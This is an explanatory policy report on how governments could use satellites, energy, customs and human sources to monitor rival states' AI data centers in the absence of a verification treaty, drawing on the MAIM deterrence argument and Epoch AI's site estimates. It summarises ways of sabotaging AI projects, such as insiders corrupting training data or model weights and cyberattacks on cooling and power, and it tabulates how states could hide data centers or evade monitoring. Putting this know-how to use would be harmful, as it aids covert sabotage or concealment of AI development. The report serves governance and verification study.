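# Watching rival states' large AI data centers with national intelligence until formal verification exists

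## The standoff, and the difference between watching and verifying

Monitoring a rival's AI compute means estimating, without the rival's help, how much specialized computing power it has for training and running AI, where the machines are and what they might be doing. Intelligence services have done comparable work on missiles and reactors for decades. They have reason to do it for AI because the most capable systems come out of very large data centers, which are full of expensive chips and can use as much electricity as a town, and because some researchers and technology executives believe that the first state to build a powerful enough system could gain a decisive advantage over every other. No treaty limits the size of a state's AI projects. If states signed one tomorrow, they would have no agreed way to check compliance, such as the reactor inspections carried out by the International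 Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. Until they have one, each government depends on what its own satellites, analysts and spies can find out.

### Why states might fear a rival's project, and how fear could hold them back

A government with an AI system far ahead of its rivals' could use it to design weapons, break into networks or outproduce them, and they would have little means of responding. If it lost control of the system, the harm would spread beyond its borders. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that major powers increasingly see the most advanced AI as a national security priority, which raises the risk of an arms race. A lead could also widen quickly once AI systems do the research that produces their successors. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects them to do a substantial share of that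 research, perhaps all of it, by the time any international agreement enters into force.

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a theory of deterrence based on this fear. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed Scale AI, a supplier of training data. They called the theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It runs roughly as follows.

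1. A government that sees a rival closing in on a monopoly over advanced AI treats this as a threat to its survival, whether or not the rival can control what it builds.
2. It can find out about the project. To spy on most companies, the three authors think, "all that is necessary is a Slack or iPhone zero-day software exploit", meaning a flaw in office chat or phone software that the manufacturer has not yet discovered.
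3. Knowing the target, it can disable it. Insiders can corrupt the training data or the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and hackers can degrade a training run in ways that look like ordinary bugs. If that fails, there are open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, and in the last resort missiles.
4. The rival cannot protect itself. Nothing now stops a hypersonic missile from reaching a data center above ground. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the several hundreds of billions of dollars, and saboteurs could interfere during the construction.
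5. Both governments can follow this reasoning. Each expects to lose any project that looks like a bid for dominance, so neither makes one.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang regard the resulting stalemate as the default, which arises without a treaty once both sides understand their position.

Every later step depends on step 2. A government cannot sabotage a project it has not found. It also has to tell a bid for dominance from a data center that runs chatbots for paying customers, and do so while there is still time to act. The rival has to believe that others are watching, because a state confident of its secrecy has little reason to fear sabotage.

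*Superintelligence Strategy* acknowledges much of this. It wants states to use the threat of sabotage as leverage to demand transparency, including inspections, so that they "need not rely on espionage alone to decide whether maiming is justified". Its model is the Open Skies Treaty, under which unarmed aircraft flew over other countries' territory to show that nobody was hiding missile deployments. In the longer term, it envisions AI systems that examine a rival's code on site and report only whether the facility is creating dangerous new models, which it calls "speculative but increasingly plausible". MAIM thus begins with spying and is meant to develop into verification. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that observing a rival is harder than *Superintelligence Strategy* acknowledges.

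### Two ways of knowing what a rival is doing

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, defines verification as confirming whether actors comply with rules they have agreed on. Without a rule there is nothing to verify. For treaties, *formal verification* means agreed checks such as declarations of what each side owns, visits by inspectors and monitoring devices that both sides accept. (In computer science, the term means a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification.) *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives a good example of how deep such checks can go. IAEA inspectors verify the design information of nuclear plants, and data center inspectors could do the same to make sure that a building has no hidden room with an undeclared cluster of chips, something a satellite cannot do.

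*National technical means* are the ways a state can monitor another without its cooperation. The phrase appeared in 1972 in SALT I, the first agreements by which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles, and The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* describes it as a euphemism for reconnaissance satellites. Its meaning has never been quite fixed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) counts overflight photography, seismographs and intelligence-gathering under the term. The American military has been giving the term up. The Federation of American Scientists noticed that the Defense Department's dictionary dropped the abbreviation between May and June 2019. Strictly, the term covers technical collection, chiefly satellites and intercepted signals, and leaves out spies and defectors. That exclusion is awkward for AI, since an engineer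 on a project may know things about it that no sensor can detect.

Agreements between the rivals also helped national monitoring during the Cold War. Scher points out that arms control treaties from SALT I to New START expressly authorized national technical means and forbade each party to interfere with the other's. In a standoff without an agreement, neither side has made that promise, and a rival may hide, disguise or jam whatever it likes.

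The watcher also lacks a declaration to check its images against. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, values satellites and aircraft as a continuous, unintrusive check, less precise than an inspection but good enough to expose major discrepancies between the infrastructure a state declares and what it has built. Where states declare nothing, analysts must first compile the list of infrastructure themselves.

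Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, use "verification" more broadly, for any process by which states assess each other's compliance, whether unilateral or cooperative. In cooperative verification, one state, the Prover, tries to demonstrate that it is following the agreement, and another, the Verifier, examines the evidence. They write that unilateral techniques can show the broad shape of a rival's activity, such as its investment in compute or power infrastructure, but cannot reliably show the details of its computations. They doubt that even very capable cyber operations could give lasting access to everything that runs in a rival's data centers.

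This is a real disagreement with step 2 of the MAIM argument, though both claims could be true. A flaw in a chat program may well expose what one company's staff are planning this month. But the exploit would have to keep working at every developer and any secret government site before a spy could treat finding nothing as evidence that nothing was going on.

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules about data-center computations, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They think monitoring devices outside the chip, for example in the network gear, could take as little as several months of focused work, whereas new features inside the chips would need several years to reach a meaningful part of the world's stock. Expert estimates collected by the UN Scientific Advisory Board for hardware checks between states range from two years and tens of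 millions of dollars to total impossibility. The five years begin only when governments make a serious effort, so states could easily still be relying on unilateral means in the 2030s.

### Ten methods, sorted by what they ask of the watched state

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to catch a state that breaks an AI agreement, either with a data center that exceeds agreed limits or with a training run that the agreement forbids. It sorts the methods by the consent each requires. Five need no approval from the suspected state, three need that state to let inspectors in, and two need an agreement that includes the makers of advanced chips. The paper also describes ways to evade each method.

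| Method | What it relies on | How a state might evade it |
|---|---|---|
| **No consent** | | |
| Remote sensing | Visual and infrared images of buildings, cooling units and heat | Build underground; pump the heat into a large body of water |
| Energy monitoring | Grid data from espionage, or devices that measure grid activity | Mask the consumption; put the data center inside a power plant |
| Customs data | Unexplained surges in imports of chips and components | Make chips at home; use older ones |
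| Financial intelligence | Banks' reports of large or unusual hardware purchases | Buy through shell corporations |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors or local residents | Impose secrecy; keep the organization small |
| **Access** | | |
| Data center inspections | Chip identifiers, activity logs, training records | Hide hardware; doctor the logs |
| Chip factory inspections | Floor area and number of machines, which bound the output | Conceal production capacity |
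| AI developer inspections | Code reviews and staff interviews | Conceal code; work in an organization not registered as an AI developer |
| **Special hardware** | | |
| Chip location tracking | Chips that report where they are | Modify the chip; fake the location |
| Chip-based reporting | Low-level software that signals forbidden uses | Alter that software; distribute the training |

In an unverified standoff, only the methods in the top five rows of the table remain, and they vary widely in how much they depend on the rival. Satellites can watch from orbit without the rival's cooperation. Customs records help most if the chips cross the watcher's own border or an ally's. Energy monitoring, as the group describes it, requires either stolen grid data or instruments on the rival's grid, and a competent security service will try to prevent both. Whistleblowers need a safe way to make contact,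 and the group concedes that a determined state could physically or digitally cut them off. Its remedy is regular interviews with employees, but these would need the state's permission and so belong further down the table.

Wasil and colleagues conclude that the no-consent methods can plausibly detect large-scale AI infrastructure and odd patterns in energy use, hardware imports and payments. The methods do poorly against software violations and concerted concealment, so they are much better at finding a prohibited data center than a prohibited training run. Combining them might help, since a state that buries its cooling system still has to get chips from somewhere. However, these conclusions rest on analogies with nuclear and financial monitoring. The group came up with the evasion techniques itself, and its list of future work includes a proper exercise in which one team hides a project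 and another looks for it.

Hardware methods have the further trouble that a great many advanced chips are already in circulation without any such mechanism.

### What there is to watch

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, that houses computers and keeps them powered and cool. In an AI data center, the main computers hold chips that perform enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia, the American company that leads the market, sells its H100 chip in servers of eight. The servers sit in tall metal cabinets called racks, and fast cables join the racks into a cluster that can work on one problem as if it were a single machine. Nearly all the electricity the chips use becomes heat, so the building needs fans or liquid cooling indoors, and equipment on the roof or beside the walls to release the heat into the air or water outside. Power usually arrives over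 high-voltage lines at a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. Batteries and diesel generators supply power during outages.

Much of this is in the open, and the three MAIM authors write that satellite imagery makes undeclared data centers easy to detect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also rates satellite detection of data-center construction as highly feasible, but warns that the images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers and may not always distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings.

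Large training runs are concentrated in a few very large sites because training is one computation divided among all the chips. Each chip works through its share, then exchanges results with the others before the next step can begin, and this repeats a vast number of times over weeks or months. Cables within a site carry that traffic fast, while long-distance lines carry less of it and add delay, which leaves chips idle. Running a finished model is easier to spread out because each user's request is a separate small job that any suitable machine can handle, wherever it is. Training is concentrated for engineering convenience, and engineers are working on ways to distribute it across sites. Harack and colleagues make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to train large models across many distant data centers with minimal loss of efficiency.

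A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. Analysts measure the size of a training run in FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful systems of 2024 at about 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, training compute has doubled about every six months over the past decade, which is a sixteenfold increase every two years.

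An *H100-equivalent* is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a chip three times as fast counts as three. The unit lets an analyst add up different chips, but it ignores differences in memory and in the links between chips. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in a number format common in training. If real training achieves a third of that, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP keeps just under 4,000 H100s busy for three months, and a run sixteen times as large needs about 60,000 for the same period. Research can take far less computing power. According to an analysis that Scher cites, about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, or around 10²¹ FLOP. He considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable.

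*IT power* is the electricity that the computing equipment draws, in megawatts (MW). Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 60,000 chips draw up to about 75 MW, plus a little for networking and storage. Cooling and electrical losses add to the site's total. Newer chips do more work per watt, so converting megawatts into H100-equivalents requires some idea of which chips are inside.

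From outside, a government can hope to learn that a site exists, how much power it could use and, within limits, how many chips it could hold. It mostly cannot see what the chips are computing. Wasil and colleagues say warning signs should be early, arriving before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage, and reliable, so that a violation would very probably be detected. A standoff without a treaty needs both at least as much, because a government that misreads what it sees may attack a harmless data center or race against a project that does not exist. Can each side see enough, without the other's consent, for neither to feel forced to strike or to race?

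## Deciding how large a project must be visible

An analyst first has to choose a detection target, the smallest project that the intelligence service must not miss. A service can't find every cluster of a few dozen chips, but it may miss the project it fears if it looks only for the biggest campuses. Treaty proposals usually express the target as a *compute threshold*, the amount of compute above which a project counts as dangerous enough to restrict or watch. Satellite images don't show how many FLOP a project uses, so the analyst has to convert the threshold into a number of chips running for a certain time.

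### From FLOP to chips and months

The conversion takes one line:

training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × utilization × time

*Utilization* is the fraction of its rated speed that a chip achieves in real work. Chips lose the rest while they wait for data or for each other, or while technicians replace a broken machine. Take 10,000 H100-equivalents, each rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and assume 40% utilization. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, so they reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 250,000 seconds, or about three days. The same sum for other sizes gives:

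| Training compute | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

One H100 performs about 10²² FLOP in 290 days, so an analyst can divide the threshold by 10²² to get the number of H100s a project of that length needs.

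The times in the table depend on assumptions about chip speed and utilization. The speed is Nvidia's rating for 16-bit numbers. Nvidia rates the same chip about twice as fast for 8-bit numbers, which some developers now use for part of their training. Developers seldom publish their utilization. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), assumes 50% utilization with 8-bit numbers when it estimates the cost of training runs. Under those assumptions, 100,000 chips would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months instead of nearly ten. If utilization is only a third, every time in the table is a fifth longer. The table is therefore accurate to within a factor of two or three, which is small compared with the uncertainties discussed next.

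A state might try to make up for having fewer chips by training for longer. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development. But suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result tenfold each year. A state with 10,000 chips that starts a run of 10²⁷ FLOP today finishes in eight years. If it waits a year to start, it needs only 10²⁶ FLOP for the same result and finishes less than two years from now. Runs longer than about a year therefore gain a state very little, so the number of chips is the main thing to look for.

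### Where proposed agreements draw the line

There is no agreed threshold, but several groups have suggested one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and their verification, four of which give figures. The strictest, the MIRI draft, bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring above 10²². According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁵, while Miotti and colleagues would ban them above 10²⁷ and require a license from 10²⁵, as would Aguirre.

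The limits in the bans thus differ by a factor of a thousand. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would reach the lower one in three days and the higher one in eight years.

Miotti and Aguirre also cap the speed of a cluster, at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s at their rated speed. A speed cap is more useful to outside observers than a cap on the size of a training run, because speed depends on the hardware, which they can estimate from floor space and electricity. The size of a training run also depends on how long the machines work on it and what else they do.

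MIRI's reasons for setting its line so low also apply to intelligence services. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would take, and MIRI thinks that setting the line too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. Some capable models are already only slightly above the line. The draft puts DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. To enforce the line, the draft would confine every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, to monitored facilities. That might work with inspectors and declarations, but without them no intelligence service can search a rival's territory for every half-million-dollar purchase of computers.

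Frontier projects are much bigger. As of September 2026, Epoch AI listed the training run for xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take 100,000 H100s about 145 days. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend has held since Grok 4's release in July 2025, someone may have trained a model with more than 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP without publishing the figure.

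However, the biggest training run does not necessarily produce the best model. GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI concentrated on *post-training* a smaller model. Post-training is the later phase in which developers refine a model that has already learned from a huge body of text (*pre-training*). Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* adds that assessors did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller rivals, and that the large companies spend much of their compute on experiments to find the best training recipe. An analyst who ranks a rival's projects by size alone could easily watch the wrong one.

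A low threshold also has a drawback, because one that singles out a handful of projects today will soon include many ordinary commercial ones. Epoch AI dates the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP to February 2025 and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

The treaty proposals are also designed for a different purpose, which is to set out what states could safely permit if everyone complied. A government in a MAIM standoff wants to know which project could give its rival a decisive lead, and that project is probably at or beyond the frontier. But the government may also fear a particular capability, such as help with designing weapons, even in the hands of a developer far behind the leaders. These two fears require watching for projects of different sizes, and those sizes are changing in opposite directions.

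### How fast the requirement falls

Algorithmic progress is the reduction, through better algorithms and data, in the compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), reports that the compute requirement for language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a roughly threefold fall each year. That estimate covers only pre-training. Newer estimates of the rate are higher and much less certain.

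Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that capability grows in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = k × log(compute) + b

The quality of a model's recipe is b, and k is how much the model gains from more compute when the recipe stays the same. Across three families of Meta's Llama models, k averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential shows that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls about sixfold a year. The main weakness is the estimate of k, which rests on twelve models. Two of the Llama families imply a fourfold or fivefold fall each year and the third implies twentyfold, so the full range runs from no fall to fiftyfold. A variant that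 follows the models with the best recipes gives about ninefold, with a range of three to forty.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used a simpler method. For each of several scores on a composite index of AI tests, it found the model that reached the score with the least compute at each date, and fitted a line through those models. The compute needed to reach a given score fell sixteenfold a year on the median line and nearly sixtyfold on a weighted average. The post's best guess, after considering other work, is twentyfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Consistent with these estimates, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba released seven and a half months after an earlier one used about a tenth of the compute and scored higher.

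The method is sensitive to outliers, and at one score level it gives a roughly 30,000-fold annual fall in the compute needed. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic objected that developers tune newer models to the tests, and that models which reason at length before answering shift some of the compute from training to use. Even so, he and the post's author made similar forecasts of the least compute anyone would need to match a September 2025 DeepSeek model a year later. The author expected a twentyfold reduction and the critic nearly thirteenfold, though the critic thought such comparisons overstate real algorithmic progress.

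In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of a tenfold fall each year, counting post-training, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. This is between the other estimates. Its author calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

To see what this does to the detection target, take a capability that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today, or 100,000 H100-equivalents for 290 days. If the trend holds for two years, the same capability needs:

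| Yearly fall | Estimate | FLOP after two years | H100-equivalents for 290 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, for 2012–2023 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 11,000 |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 2,800 |
| 10× | Epoch AI | 10²⁵ | 1,000 |
| 20× | MIRI | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 250 |

The answer is 25,000 chips at one end of Epoch AI's interval and 40 at the other. These figures are extrapolated from noisy data, so the last column is not a forecast to plan around. But even at the slowest rate in the table, a very large data center becomes a medium-sized one within two years.

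The fall may be less steep for small projects. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about 6 times less compute than an older design in tiny runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less in runs thirty times larger. If many improvements work this way, smaller projects benefit less from them. Ho and colleagues assumed the same rate of progress at every scale because they had too little data to test that assumption.

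Much of the measured progress may also come from imitation. In *distillation*, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance for about 3% of its training compute. Followers' projects shrink as a result, but a state trying to take the lead has no better model to copy, so its project stays large and grows with the frontier. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the equivalent of Grok 4's run would use more than 10²⁸ FLOP in two years, which would take over a million H100-equivalents for 290 days.

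A rival may also use stolen or leaked algorithmic insights, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn could save it years. These insights would sharply cut the number of chips it needs without changing anything a satellite can see.

Newer hardware also makes projects physically smaller. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the chip designer Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of the TPU chips it makes with Google in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent in computing power to 2 million H100s. At that ratio, 4,000 TPUs match 10,000 H100s. Faster chips generally draw more power each, so the building and its electricity supply shrink more slowly than the chip count.

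### Do short timelines help the watchers?

If the computing power needed to train a dangerous AI system falls every year, such projects will be easiest to detect in the next few years. An early arrival of dangerous AI may therefore favor the states watching for it. Developers who build the first such system within two or three years will need tens of thousands of chips in very large buildings, but in fifteen years the same project might fit into an office basement.

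Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, supplies most of the premises, although he uses them to urge governments to prepare for a treaty rather than to defend espionage. He estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips. Weighted by performance, most AI chips are now in relatively few large data centers, and he expects them to spread unless governments intervene. Epoch AI's overview reports that five American companies owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Both claims can be true, because the number of chips elsewhere can grow even as these companies' share rises. A hidden project needs only enough chips, whatever share of the world's total they make up.

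The argument holds best if timelines are short because developers keep building larger clusters. If they are short because algorithms are improving faster than expected, the required compute is also falling faster, so small projects would become sufficient sooner too. A rival could also use a large site that already exists. Epoch AI estimates that the campus Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents. On the assumptions used above, those chips could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about six weeks. Even a country that had known about the campus for years would see no change outside when the run began, so it would have little warning. Developers can also already divide some training among sites, so 100,000 H100s might be spread across 20 data centers of 5,000 each.

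A more serious objection is that the dangerous step may not be a large training run at all. Barnett points out that a model trained on 100,000 chips can run on only a few. If it can do AI research, many copies of it could improve algorithms simply by working. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that if this process can speed itself up through software alone, hardware limits become irrelevant to how quickly AI grows powerful. A thousand AI researchers working around the clock would need 8,000 chips if each occupied eight of its own, and probably far fewer, since one server can handle many requests at once. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance also drops five- to tenfold a year.

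Post-training raises a similar difficulty. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that if fine-tuning, a modest round of further training, can make an existing model dangerous, then even a small amount of compute is dangerous. MIRI's draft bans post-training above 10²³ FLOP, which 100 H100-equivalents reach in 29 days. A state could start from published or stolen weights.

This objection is right that some dangerous projects would be small, but it is less convincing as an account of how a state would win a race. AIs doing research need chips for experiments as well as for thinking, and a literature review described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the most important algorithmic advances took large amounts of compute to develop and validate. The innovations Scher points to, which took little compute, do not contradict this, since they may not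 include the most important ones. A later Epoch AI report, from July 2026, argues that even millions of virtual researchers could be held up by the difficulty of dividing their work and combining the results. A small secret laboratory would therefore probably progress more slowly than an open one with a hundred times the chips. It would also need a very capable model to start with, which someone would first have to train on a large cluster.

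For an intelligence service working without a treaty, 10,000 H100-equivalents is currently a defensible target. A site of that size can perform 10²⁵ FLOP in a month, the threshold at which one of the four proposals bans training and two others require a license. It draws about 10 MW, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider it roughly the smallest site that satellites reliably detect, so the target is partly chosen for convenience. Smaller projects, including most post-training and the work of a modest team of AI researchers, have to be found through human or cyber sources. The target will also become outdated. If the compute required for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a capability that takes 10,000 chips running for a month today will take 1,000 chips in a year's time.

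## Finding and measuring data centers from satellites

An AI data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents takes up a building or two in a country that may cover millions of square kilometers, so analysts usually start with a hint of where to look rather than scan the whole country. They then use satellite images to confirm and measure what is there. The most detailed public example is Epoch AI's map of AI data centers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes each step closely enough to show what a government could learn from orbit and where it would have to guess.

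### From a lead to a confirmed site

Epoch AI gets its leads from company announcements, news reports, commercial databases, social media and its own earlier list of chip clusters. Some leads give only a rough location. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers looked over images of much of the county until they noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land with buildings that resembled an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Companies reuse their designs, so each confirmed site makes the next one easier to recognize. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in New Albany, Ohio, the researchers also came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

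An intelligence service watching a rival has fewer press releases to work from, but it may have intercepted messages, informants or records of electricity supply. The rest of its work is much the same.

The European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images, but each pixel is ten meters across, so the images are useful for little beyond spotting cleared land and new buildings. Commercial satellites take images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less, sharp enough to count the fans on a cooling unit. A recent commercial image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, according to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists study by a trained imagery analyst. A government can afford as many as it wants, but clouds will still spoil some of them.

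From above, a data hall is a large building with a flat, pale roof, and so is a warehouse. Analysts tell them apart by the equipment outside:

- **Cooling equipment** stands on the roof or beside the walls. Cooling towers, which release heat by evaporating water, are big blocks with a row of large round fans on top. Air-cooled chillers are smaller boxes with many small fans.
- **Backup generators**, usually diesel, are plain rectangular units without fans, lined up along the side of the hall.
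- **A substation** in the United States is typically an open gray lot with transformers and steel frames. In China and in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates (UAE), it may be inside a building of its own.

A warehouse has trucks and loading bays around its edges. The Federation of American Scientists stresses that these patterns are guidelines. A power plant may be miles away from the data center it supplies, and a substation next door may serve a different customer.

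A series of satellite images shows how fast a site is growing. Builders clear the land, lay foundations, put up the steel frame, add the roof and walls, and then install the cooling and electrical equipment. An image taken in the few weeks between the foundations and the roof may show how the rows of racks will run. Among the large American sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the time from the start of construction to 1,000 MW of total power ranged from one year to 3.6 years. An agency that watches a site from the start of construction therefore gets at least a year's warning before it reaches that size, while one that first learns of the site when the roof is on gets a few months.

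### From fans to megawatts

Because a site has to shed the heat from its chips, the cooling equipment gives a rough measure of the power they draw. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a model that estimates a unit's cooling capacity from its type, the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it takes up. The analyst then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

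The overhead accounts for the heat from power supplies and lights. To get a facility's total power, Epoch AI multiplies its IT power by 1.2 for the giant cloud companies and by 1.4 for others, unless it has better information about the site.

At Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, a high-resolution image shows seven cooling towers beside one building, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives them a combined capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document lists their water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, or about 212 MW by standard industry conversions. These estimates of cooling capacity agree closely, but *Google Omaha* (Epoch AI, 2026) lists only 79 MW of IT power for each building on the site, little more than a third of what the towers could handle. Google may have bought spare towers for hot days and breakdowns, or left room for machines that use more power. An analyst who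 had only the image and assumed the towers were running at full capacity would have overestimated the building's IT power by a factor of more than two.

Specification sheets suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what the model gives, depending on how the operator runs it. The errors have been smaller in practice. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the cooling model's result was between 77% and 118% of that figure. The agreement is partly due to the researchers having tuned the model on those same figures. They estimate an 80% chance that any one IT power estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

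Independent sources narrow the range of power estimates. Epoch AI had six for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, including reported figures and calculations from the cooling equipment and the chips. They gave between 139 and 190 MW of total power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Air-quality permits are among the most useful sources for American sites because they list the diesel generators and their power, although operators increasingly install fewer generators than the whole site would need. A rival government has no reason to put such permits online, so estimates for its sites will tend to have wider error bars than those for American ones.

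The largest errors come from misidentifying the equipment. When the researchers first applied the cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, they got 1,500 MW because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. They caught the mistake because the figure was far too high for a building of that size, but a similar mistake that gave a plausible figure might have gone unnoticed. Some buildings have no visible cooling equipment to count. The standard Amazon design has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed closer together. For now, though, the cooling model wouldn't work on a rival's data center that copied it, even if the rival made no special effort at concealment.

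### From megawatts to chips

Converting power into computing capacity takes one more division:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overheads)

An H100 and its share of the rest of the server account for about 1.25 kilowatts, and Epoch AI adds 14% for networking and storage outside the server. A site with 100 MW of IT power could therefore hold about 70,000 H100s, or a smaller number of newer chips.

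Satellite images don't show which chips are inside a data center, so Epoch AI usually infers the chip type from who owns the site and what that company was buying about three months before the building opened. This works for companies whose purchases are well known. For a government laboratory, it would depend on the chip records discussed in a later section.

The table below gives Epoch AI's latest figures for three large American sites, along with figures for the Google site in Omaha and for two sites in Inner Mongolia, the last two from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) and *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026). The last column is the second number divided by the first. Epoch AI compares chips by their peak speed with 8-bit numbers.

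| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Google Omaha, Nebraska | 237 | 199,000 | 840 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab, China | 221 | 123,000 | 560 |
| Huawei Horinger, China | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |

Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, has about 1.5 times as much compute per megawatt as New Carlisle, where Amazon uses its own chips. Abilene has about 2.6 times as much per megawatt as Horinger. An analyst who knew a site's power exactly but not what was inside could misjudge its compute by that much.

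The three buildings now running in Omaha are a cleaner example because they have the same owner and location, and each has an estimated power of 79 MW. The first, which opened in April 2024, holds about 40,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 48,000. The third, which Epoch AI thinks opened around the end of June 2026, holds about 111,000. Google could presumably replace the chips in the first building with new ones and nearly triple its compute, and the building would look the same from above.

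These estimates also jump when analysts look again. In late November 2026, Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW and 1.11 million H100-equivalents. A few days later it listed the figures in the table, which are about a third higher. The analysts had probably caught up with work finished earlier, since SpaceXAI did not install 300 MW of computers in those few days. The figure for New Carlisle is also above the roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI gave before. Because the record for power at a single site doubles every ten months, an estimate from last winter can easily be half the true figure.

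### A Chinese campus, image by image

Huawei's campus at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, is closer to what an intelligence service would face. There are no American permit files for it, and Huawei makes the chips itself. Epoch AI followed its construction through a series of images:

| Date | What the images showed | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Land clearing in three zones | 0 | 0 |
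| February 2025 | Building 1 structurally complete; Building 4 missing some cooling towers | 0 | 0 |
| June 2025 | Fans turning at Building 1 | 42 | 19,000 |
| March 2026 | Water vapor above Building 1; a crane still over Building 4 | 42 | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Fans turning and cars parked at Building 4 | 87 | 41,000 |
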